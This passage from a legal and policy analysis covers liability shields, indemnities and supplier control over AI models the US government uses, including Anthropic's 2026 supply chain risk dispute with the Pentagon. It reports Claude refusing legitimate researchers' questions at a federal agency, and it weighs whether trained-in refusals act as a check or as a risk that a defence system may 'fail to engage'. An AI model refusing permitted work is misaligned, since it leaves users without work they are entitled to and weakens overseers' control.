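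The FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on 10 July 2008, required judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified any one of five things. Three concerned help that a company had given under a court order or other specified legal authority, and one was that the company had not helped at all. The remaining one was written for these cases. It covered help with an antiterrorism programme that the president had authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, if officials had told the company in writing that the president had authorised the activity and that it had been determined to be lawful. Judges had to dismiss the suit even if that determination was wrong.

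A judge had to accept the certification unless it lacked "substantial evidence", a lenient standard. If the attorney general declared that disclosure would harm national security, the judge had to examine the evidence in private and could not reveal which ground applied, so a customer could lose her lawsuit without learning whether her telephone company had done anything.

Attorney General Mukasey filed his certification that September, and Walker dismissed the suits in June 2009. The customers argued that Congress had unconstitutionally let the attorney general decide which cases could proceed. An appeals court rejected that argument in 2011, and in 2012 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

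The 2008 Act did not protect the government from lawsuits, but other rules, such as sovereign immunity, did. In 2010 Walker ruled that the government had unlawfully wiretapped an Islamic charity, and he awarded damages to two of its lawyers. The appeals court reversed him in 2012 because the provision they had sued under did not waive sovereign immunity. The Act left customers without their lawsuits or compensation, but it did order inspectors general to review the surveillance programme. Their unclassified report, published in July 2009, gave customers a partial audit.

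Congress could protect AI suppliers from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service lists new protection for contractors in combat among Congress's options after *Hencely*, and cites an existing law that shields contractors in atomic weapons testing.

### The traveller's four claims

The traveller could first ask a court to order the border agency to stop using its model. Section 702 permits the suit, and the wartime exclusion does not apply to a civilian agency at an airport. She must show that the harm is likely to recur, which she might be able to do if she flies often and officers keep stopping her. The agency would probably invoke an immigration statute that bars every court except the Supreme Court from blocking the operation of certain inspection and detention rules as a whole. A judge might therefore be more willing to order the agency to correct her record or test the model than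 to shut the model down.

Her second claim would seek money from the United States for false imprisonment. The Federal Tort Claims Act generally excludes such claims but allows them for the acts of law enforcement officers. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), a family sued after an FBI team raided the wrong house near Atlanta, an error the team's leader blamed on his GPS device. The Supreme Court held that the discretionary-function exception can still bar claims over officers' acts, and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether it did so here. The traveller should avoid attacking the choice of model or the detention threshold, because those look like policy decisions. She would do better to argue that officers failed to compare her date of birth with the one on the wanted person's file, especially if a rule required them to.

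Her third claim, against the officer who detained her, would almost certainly fail. The Supreme Court has cited border security as a reason to refuse such suits, and probably no earlier ruling clearly barred officers from relying on an AI ranking. If she sued him under state law, federal law would normally make the United States the defendant in his place.

The supplier is more exposed to liability. The *Boyle* defence fails on the specifications because the supplier sold a general-purpose model. It also fails on the duty to warn if the supplier's engineers, who knew that the model confused similar names, never told the agency. Appeals courts also disagree about whether *Boyle* covers civilian equipment. Even if the defence failed, she would still have to prove under state law that the company owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness caused a detention ordered by a human officer.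 If the company needed classified records to defend itself, the state secrets privilege could still end the suit.

### Whether immunity makes people careless

One argument for immunity is that without it, officials who feared personal liability might hesitate in an emergency, and suppliers might charge more or refuse the work. Judges also have good reason not to let a jury decide how much risk an army should accept. These arguments are strongest for choices that only a government can make, and much weaker for a company's failure to test its own software.

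The opposite fear is that immunity makes people less careful. Evidence on this is mixed, and little of it concerns security agencies. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over negligent treatment but their relatives could. It found suggestive evidence that immunity cut spending on inpatient care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) examined a law that ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once the aircraft were 18 years old. Accidents became less likely after that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care.

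Neither finding transfers easily to the border agency. A doctor sees what happens to her patient and a pilot may die in a crash, but officials who rely on a bad ranking are not detained themselves and may never count how often the ranking is wrong.

*Hencely* is closer to the subject but proves little. Army investigators found that Fluor's supervisors showed "unreasonable complacency" two years after the appeals court had adopted its broad protection for contractors. But the Supreme Court noted that the Pentagon had warned contractors in 2008 not to expect a blanket defence, so Fluor may not have been relying on one.

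Joseph Nacchio, the former head of the telephone company Qwest, said through his lawyer in 2006 that he had refused the government's requests for customers' call records because it had no warrant or other legal process and he thought the requests broke privacy law. One executive's account, given after the surveillance became public, can't show how much the threat of lawsuits mattered. But Congress later gave legal immunity to companies that had agreed to help, so an AI supplier facing a similar request today has less reason to refuse.

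## Indemnity and liability caps for suppliers

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, so a supplier that has one can lose in court and still pay nothing, even without immunity. If the border agency's supplier had immunity, the traveller would get no money from it for her night in a cell. If the government had indemnified the supplier instead, she could win her case and collect, but taxpayers would pay. A liability cap limits what the supplier owes, and the victims bear any loss above the limit.

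### The ban on open-ended promises

Commercial software terms often require the customer to indemnify the supplier against claims arising from the customer's use of the product. A private company can agree to this, but a federal agency usually can't. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit more money than Congress has appropriated, or to commit money before Congress appropriates it, unless another law allows it. If the border agency had $20 million for software and promised to pay whatever a court might award against its supplier, the promise would have no upper limit. An official who accepted those terms would break the law even if nobody ever sued. Since 2013, a standard clause in federal contracts has made such promises unenforceable against the government.

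The Anti-Deficiency Act also makes it hard for a supplier to claim that the government made an unwritten promise to reimburse it. Veterans sued the manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military used in Vietnam, and the companies settled for $180 million. Two of them then asked the government to reimburse their share. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused, partly because the Act would have barred officials from making an open-ended promise.

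Software contracts often also cap what the supplier owes its customer, for example at one year's fees. That cap would bind the border agency but not the traveller, who didn't sign the contract.

### Public Law 85-804

The main exception to the ban is Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958. It lets the president authorise agencies to make contracts without regard to other contracting laws if this would "facilitate the national defense". According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions* (2026), these agencies include the Pentagon and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. An indemnity under this law can exceed the money Congress has appropriated. Agencies must give Congress's armed services committees 60 days' notice of other commitments above $150 million under the same law, but indemnities are exempt from this rule.

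Only the head of the agency can approve an indemnity. The company must first list its insurance and identify an "unusually hazardous" or nuclear risk. The contracting officer must confirm that the risk could cost more than the company can reasonably insure against, and that the company is complying with the government's safety requirements. The regulation doesn't define "unusually hazardous", so the parties agree on a definition in each contract. Indemnities typically cover work with nuclear facilities or highly volatile fuels, according to Mother Jones' *Does KBR Have a Secret Get-out-of-Court-Free Card?* (2010). An AI model that steers missiles might qualify, but one that ranks travellers probably would not, because an insurer could cover the cost of wrongly detaining someone overnight.

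FAR 52.250-1, the standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (2026), covers third-party claims for death, personal injury and property damage, along with reasonable legal costs. It doesn't cover losses that insurance pays, insurance deductibles, or any risk the contract leaves out. If a company reduces its insurance after approval, the government's liability doesn't increase.

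Under the exclusion for wilful misconduct, a company whose senior managers deliberately cause harm loses its cover for damage to its own property and for most claims by the government, but keeps its cover for claims by injured outsiders. This helps victims when the company cannot afford to compensate them, but it means that taxpayers can end up paying for deliberate wrongdoing.

The government may also take over the defence of a claim, settle it, or pay the victims directly. The company must hand over its papers and follow the government's instructions. The government has good reason to want this control because it will pay the claim, but an agency could also use it to keep a system hidden. For example, if an injured person's lawyers were about to obtain the model's error records, the agency could settle the claim to keep them closed.

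### The SAFETY Act and the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism technology. A seller asks the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to designate its product under the Act. The definition of technology in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the SAFETY Act* (2025) includes information technology and can include software development, so an AI model could qualify. DHS decides how much insurance the seller must carry, which is also the most the seller can owe for harm arising from an act of terrorism. The Act doesn't require the government to pay for harm above that amount.

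DHS can also certify a designated product after reviewing its design and concluding that it is safe and works as intended. A court must then presume that the government contractor defense applies, which could free the seller from liability altogether. The presumption fails if the seller misled DHS through fraud or wilful misconduct.

This protection applies only if the secretary of homeland security determines that an act of terrorism took place. So the cap could protect the border model's supplier if the model failed to flag a bomber, but not if it flagged an innocent traveller.

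Agencies have to consider the SAFETY Act before they use Public Law 85-804 for any product that could qualify for the Act's protections. Outside the Pentagon, DHS must advise whether using the Act would be appropriate, and the director of OMB must approve the indemnity.

The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026, lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Under section 4557 of title 50, a company doesn't owe damages for acts that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Hercules*, which concerned Agent Orange manufacturers that had worked under such orders, the Supreme Court held that the provision gives a company a defence against liability but doesn't oblige the government to reimburse it. An AI supplier would have a stronger defence if the order had required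 the feature that caused the harm than if it had only required prompt delivery.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI model that screens cargo clears a container holding a bomb, which terrorists set off in a port. A court finds the supplier negligent and puts the harm at $900 million. The supplier has $200 million of insurance, the amount DHS would have required. For simplicity, ignore deductibles and legal costs, and assume that the supplier has no other defence and that any indemnity covers missed bombs.

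| | Ordinary liability | Public Law 85-804 | SAFETY Act designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Supplier pays | $700 million | $0 | $0 |
| Government pays | $0 | $700 million | $0 |
| Victims receive | $900 million | $900 million | $200 million |
| Victims' uncompensated loss | $0 | $0 | $700 million |

The first column assumes that the supplier can pay $700 million. If it had only $300 million, it would go bankrupt and the victims would receive $500 million in total, $400 million less than under Public Law 85-804. If DHS had certified the product and the government contractor defense succeeded, the victims might receive nothing from the supplier or its insurer.

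### KBR at Qarmat Ali

In March 2003 the Army hired Kellogg Brown and Root (KBR) to restore Iraq's oil facilities. One site was the Qarmat Ali water treatment plant near Basra, which was contaminated with sodium dichromate, a chemical that can cause cancer. The Defense Centers for Public Health's *Qarmat Ali Water Treatment Plant* (2026) identifies National Guard soldiers from Indiana, Oregon, West Virginia and South Carolina as potentially exposed.

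The Army secretary, Thomas White, signed an indemnity for KBR on 19 March 2003 that covered risks including the release of toxic substances. The Huffington Post (2013) later obtained it through a records request. White wrote that adequate insurance was not reasonably available and that he could not estimate what the indemnity might cost. According to Houston Press, KBR had refused to proceed unless the government extended the standard wording to cover lawsuits over the company's wilful misconduct. The standard clause, unchanged since 1984, already covers outsiders' claims over such misconduct, so the change may have mattered less than the newspaper implies.

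The military kept the agreement classified until 21 December 2012, although an Army secretary had acknowledged by 2010 that it existed. Rafferty (2013) quotes a Huffington Post report in which a Justice Department source said the department's own lawyers could not read the agreement while they were fighting KBR over it.

In November 2012, a month before the declassification, a federal jury in Oregon found KBR negligent and awarded $85 million to twelve soldiers. KBR argued that taxpayers owed the full amount plus $15 million for its legal costs. The Army disagreed. One of its contracting officers had told KBR a year earlier that the indemnity didn't cover litigation costs.

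The soldiers never collected the award. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the judgment because the Oregon court had no jurisdiction over KBR, a Texas company. The appeals court did not decide whether KBR had been careless.

The secret indemnity did not prevent an investigation. The Pentagon's inspector general published the second part of an evaluation, *Exposure to Sodium Dichromate at Qarmat Ali Iraq in 2003* (2011), while the agreement was still classified. Houston Press reported its finding that KBR had been slow to recognise and respond to the danger because it had not fully complied with the safety standards in its contract. KBR defended its work and said that the Army was supposed to provide a site free of hazards, according to Inside Defense. The evaluation came eight years after the exposure, too late to protect anyone at the plant.

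Congress responded with an amendment to the defence act for 2013, promoted by Senator Ron Wyden, that requires the Pentagon to disclose such indemnities to Congress and justify them. The Pentagon can still grant them, but experts expected it to grow more reluctant, according to *NDAA Shines Spotlight On Contractor Indemnification*, an article posted by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### Protection for AI suppliers

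No AI company appears to have announced an indemnity under Public Law 85-804 for a language model. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the terms of KBR's agreement stayed secret for almost ten years. But two companies that use AI to look for weapons, Evolv and ZeroEyes, have announced designations under the SAFETY Act. A designation does not prove that a product performs as advertised. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of overstating how well its scanners could tell weapons from harmless objects, and the company settled.

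In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which VentureBeat (2025) called the first stand-alone bill to offer AI developers a liability shield in return for disclosures about their models. It concerns AI used by licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. According to PYMNTS, Lummis denied that the bill gave blanket immunity and said that these professionals would remain responsible for their advice and decisions. Border officers are not licensed professionals, so the bill would probably not protect the supplier of the traveller-ranking model. It has no cosponsors, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it only as introduced.

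Most of the other proposals would make AI companies easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers in federal court for harm their systems cause, but it too had only been introduced by August. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would make developers liable and stop them from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit liability (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Victims could therefore lose some claims under state law while gaining others from the new duty.

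Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside organisations to assess how they manage catastrophic risks. An earlier draft would have shielded these auditors from liability, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Such a shield may make auditors more willing to take the job and report frankly, but it also gives them less to lose by being careless. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill that month. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). A broad shield for developers therefore looks unlikely in the next Congress.

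### Whether indemnity discourages inspection

The standard indemnity clause may remove a reason to examine a system, though it doesn't stop anyone from doing so. In the port example, a supplier under ordinary liability stands to lose $700 million of its own money, so it might willingly spend $5 million on tests that could find the fault. An indemnity or a SAFETY Act cap removes that loss. The supplier still has its reputation and future contracts to protect, but these may matter less if the system is secret and the agency has few alternatives.

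The insurer still has some reason to inspect, since it would lose $200 million in all three cases. It might demand tests before selling the policy. But it would pay the same whether the bomb did $200 million or $900 million of damage, so it has little reason to pay for precautions that only make the worst disasters less severe.

An indemnity gives the government a reason to inspect the model, because the government now bears the loss. But the officials who run the model may not be affected by that loss, because they don't have to set aside money when they sign the contract and the bill may arrive years after they have left.

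Critics of the KBR agreement made the same argument about incentives. Representative Earl Blumenauer warned that it might leave the company with too little reason to behave responsibly, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to its breadth. The inspector general's findings are consistent with their fears but don't show that KBR would have acted faster without the indemnity.

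The codified Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids agencies from using Public Law 85-804 in a way that "encourages carelessness and laxity". A 2025 rewrite appears to have dropped those words. In a memo, *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 50*, Koses (2025) told staff at the General Services Administration, which buys technology for many other agencies, to follow the rewrite instead of the codified text. The rewrite was meant to shorten the rules and remove wording that no statute required, so the deletion may not reflect a change of policy, but it leaves the agency's buyers without an explicit warning.

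Supporters of indemnity reply that companies would refuse dangerous work without it. KBR's reported refusal to proceed supports this, as does White's finding that the company couldn't buy adequate insurance. But the government had not invited other companies to bid, so KBR may have been using its bargaining power. AI companies already sell models to the Pentagon without any publicly known indemnity, which suggests that most of this work doesn't need it. The argument is more convincing for a model that controls explosives or a nuclear plant, where a single error could cost more than the company is worth.

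For that kind of work, the government could make indemnity conditional on an audit. Because an agency head can refuse indemnity altogether, they could require a cleared outsider to test the model and the supplier to fix any serious faults before granting it. Contracts under Public Law 85-804 must already keep the government's standard audit clause where it would otherwise apply, but that clause mainly covers costs and prices, so the government would need a separate clause to count a model's mistakes.

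If a supplier lost its indemnity for blocking an audit, victims could be left with a claim against a bankrupt company. It would be better for the government to pay them and then recover the money from the supplier. The standard clause seems to rule this out even after wilful misconduct, because it still protects the company from claims the government takes over from people it has paid. A conditional indemnity would need new wording to allow such recovery, and its audit condition would also have to bind the agency, which holds the logs. Otherwise the supplier's model could pass every laboratory test without anyone checking how many dangerous containers it was clearing at the port.

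## Who controls a model once the government has deployed it

A company that supplies a model to the government may be unable to monitor how the model is used or to shut it down. For example, it may have no way to find out how many innocent travellers were detained because of its model. This depends on whose computers the model runs on and on what the contract allows. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, in which the company had to tell the courts what it could and couldn't do to its own model.

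### What the supplier can see and stop

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin described the arrangement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's role in the deployment ends once it provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. It can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running. The government offered no evidence against this account.

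Anthropic also can't patch a deployed model the way companies patch ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. Before installation, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the new model with prompts that imitate real work, and they compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise these tests. They are useful, but they are not an audit because they are the Pentagon's own tests.

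The commercial version of Claude has software that monitors for harmful use and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker version that records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. An auditor with a clearance could start with the log of scores, if the government gave it to her.

A supplier has most of its influence over a model on a classified network before the model arrives there. Training determines much of what the model will refuse to do, and those refusals remain once it is on the network. For example, Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. If the border agency's supplier trained a better model, the supplier couldn't make the agency install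 it.

OpenAI says it handles its classified work with the Pentagon differently, keeping its models in the cloud, running its own safety software around them and assigning employees with security clearances to the work. The software could in principle block a forbidden request as it arrives, which Anthropic's software on Claude Gov cannot do. OpenAI has described the employees' role only in outline, so it is hard to judge how much they see.

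On an ordinary commercial cloud, the supplier runs the computers and controls the customer's account. This let Microsoft switch off services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025 without ever opening the unit's files. Microsoft said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Four months earlier, it had reported finding no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. But it had also acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

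### Usage policies and "any lawful use"

A usage policy is a supplier's contractual list of what customers may not do with its model. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model identifies a target and launches a strike without a human decision. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it.

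Contractual limits are weak against the US government. If a supplier thinks an agency has broken the terms, a standard clause in federal contracts for commercial products requires it to keep performing until the dispute is resolved. The General Services Administration's clause for commercial software licences also bars the supplier from suspending the government's rights unilaterally, unless the contract allows it. If an agency kept running a copy after the licence expired, the supplier could sue for copyright infringement, but only for money in the Court of Federal Claims, not for an order to stop. The government, however, can end most of its contracts whenever it likes.

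Anthropic was in an even weaker position because its usage policy had been agreed to by the companies whose platforms carried Claude, rather than by the Pentagon. If the policy had been breached, Anthropic might have had a claim against one of those companies but not against the Pentagon.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it, which leaves the law as the only limit. The agency's own lawyers interpret the law first, and their opinions may be classified. A court would rule on whether a use is lawful only if someone could show that the system had injured her, and if the state secrets privilege didn't end her case.

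The border agency's supplier might have a policy against detaining anyone solely because of a model's ranking. If its contract allowed "any lawful use", the supplier could object only if the detentions were illegal.

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's principle and announced an agreement in late February 2026, within hours of the Pentagon's announcement that it would drop Anthropic. The contract extracts OpenAI soon published allow all lawful purposes, with limits. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment in early March that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the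 service without a further change to the contract.

Critics doubted that these limits added much to existing law. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain weapons and commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't ban such weapons, so a limit tied to the directive permits whatever the directive permits. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed it, so a later, looser policy would not loosen the contract. The word "intentional" is another weak point, because an operation aimed at foreigners can incidentally collect a great deal about Americans. Outsiders can't settle these arguments from the published extracts, because other parts of the contract may change what they mean. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety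 theater" in an internal memo, according to a news report that Lin's order describes. He was not a neutral critic, because Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business.

In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with other technology companies to use their AI on its classified networks. With more suppliers to choose from, it probably has less reason to accept any one company's restrictions.

### What a contract lets the government inspect

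The government's standard audit clause, in the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation, mainly covers costs and prices. In an ordinary negotiated contract, it also lets GAO read records directly related to the contract and interview the supplier's employees about them. If the contract requires performance reports, officials may examine the data behind those reports. An agency that required an AI supplier to report error rates could therefore check how the company calculated them.

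Much of this no longer applies when an agency buys a commercial product, such as a license for a general-purpose language model. If the purchase is large enough, GAO can usually still examine records directly related to the contract. But the commercial clause doesn't require the supplier to create or keep records it wouldn't otherwise have, unless another law does. Under the regulation, agencies also generally should not require sellers of commercial software to provide technical information they don't customarily give the public. For an AI company, that could include details of the training data, which it may also protect as a trade secret.

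Agreements made under "other transaction authority" don't have to include any of the standard clauses. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million over two years, was made under this authority. For prototype projects that pay more than $5 million, the statute requires a clause giving GAO access to the supplier's records. But it exempts companies that have not recently accepted a government audit under any other agreement, and a senior contracting official can waive the clause in the public interest. Congress created these exceptions to attract companies that had never worked for the government and might not want it examining their records. That aim is reasonable for a small start-up, but less so for a company whose model the whole department uses.

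An agency can always negotiate for more than these clauses give it, though on a classified network it may not need to. The Pentagon has the model on its own systems and can test it as often as it likes. But it can't learn from testing what the supplier knows, such as which faults the engineers found and chose not to fix. Outside the agency and the supplier, only GAO staff can use these clauses.

### How a contract dispute became a security finding

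Before March 2026 the Pentagon had recorded no concern that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. It had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 they began discussing whether to put Anthropic's model Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

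Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft terms from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

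Two episodes worried the Pentagon. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic had apparently meant this as a concession, but Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions. Later, in a remark to another Pentagon contractor, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

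On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

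Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose the ban on contractors.

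A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. On 3 March Hegseth made two such designations under separate statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 applies to the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is available to federal agencies generally. Challenges under the 2018 Act must be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts at once. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

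### Where the two courts differ

On 26 March, Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the president's and Hegseth's orders. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

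On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government no longer defended this claim. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael had warned that the company might shut Claude off, but a week later he wrote only about the risk of a tampered update. The Pentagon had also checked its existing copies of Claude for malicious or unintended intrusions and didn't claim to have found any wrongdoing.

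Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this describes covert attacks and doesn't cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

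The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is such manipulation, whatever the reason. He had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions" (quoted in RedState, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026).

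The majority found a risk in the training itself, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, so it didn't matter that Anthropic couldn't reach a deployed model. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

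The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had given little weight to what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

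| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Telling Anthropic only afterwards | Unconstitutional, as nothing was urgent | Acceptable, as the Pentagon needed to act quickly |
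| Milder measures | No sign that officials considered any | Officials could reasonably reject them |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The courts disagree over why the Pentagon acted and whether it could act first and explain later, not over what the statutes mean. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, and held that section 4713 doesn't require one. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and objected only when the company refused the clause, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. This fits the wording of Hegseth's ultimatum. But Lin's account of why the Pentagon acted is more convincing, because Michael's memo lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen, which is hard to explain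 if criticism played no part.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, such as "sabotage", and would have limited it to subversive or deceptive acts. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". According to the National Law Review, the ruling could apply to any software company that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

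Henderson's worry seems justified for AI in particular, because AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI says it also runs live safety software around the models it supplies to the Pentagon. Software that can block a request as it arrives gives a supplier more power to deny a function than Anthropic has over a deployed copy of Claude. The majority's definition would appear to cover OpenAI too. If so, the statute does little to distinguish dangerous suppliers from safe ones, and the defence secretary can choose which to exclude. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the Pentagon had conceded in Lin's court that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other black-box model.

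For now, both rulings apply. Lin's injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider bans, but the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts under section 4713. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had "transformed a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government asked the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably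 take the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether a supplier should be able to say no

Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two sides disagreed about whether limits on a product's use interfere with those decisions.

The Pentagon's case is partly about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can do much about a chief executive who decides that an operation counts as mass surveillance. The case is also about speed, because an officer with missiles coming towards her ship can't telephone a company to ask whether automatic interception is allowed. And a supplier with good intentions today could have a new owner next year. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute,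 a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or condition critical technology is an operational risk even if nobody intends sabotage. Because this argument is about who decides, it applies even to restrictions that most people would support.

The supplier's case for setting limits rests on its knowledge of the product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A helicopter manufacturer that knows a rotor fails above a certain weight puts that limit in the manual, and this isn't considered an attempt to control the army. Suppliers already have a legal reason to disclose known dangers, because hiding them can lose them the government contractor defense. A supplier's refusal may also be one of the few outside checks on a classified system,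 since the people affected can't see the model and may not be able to sue.

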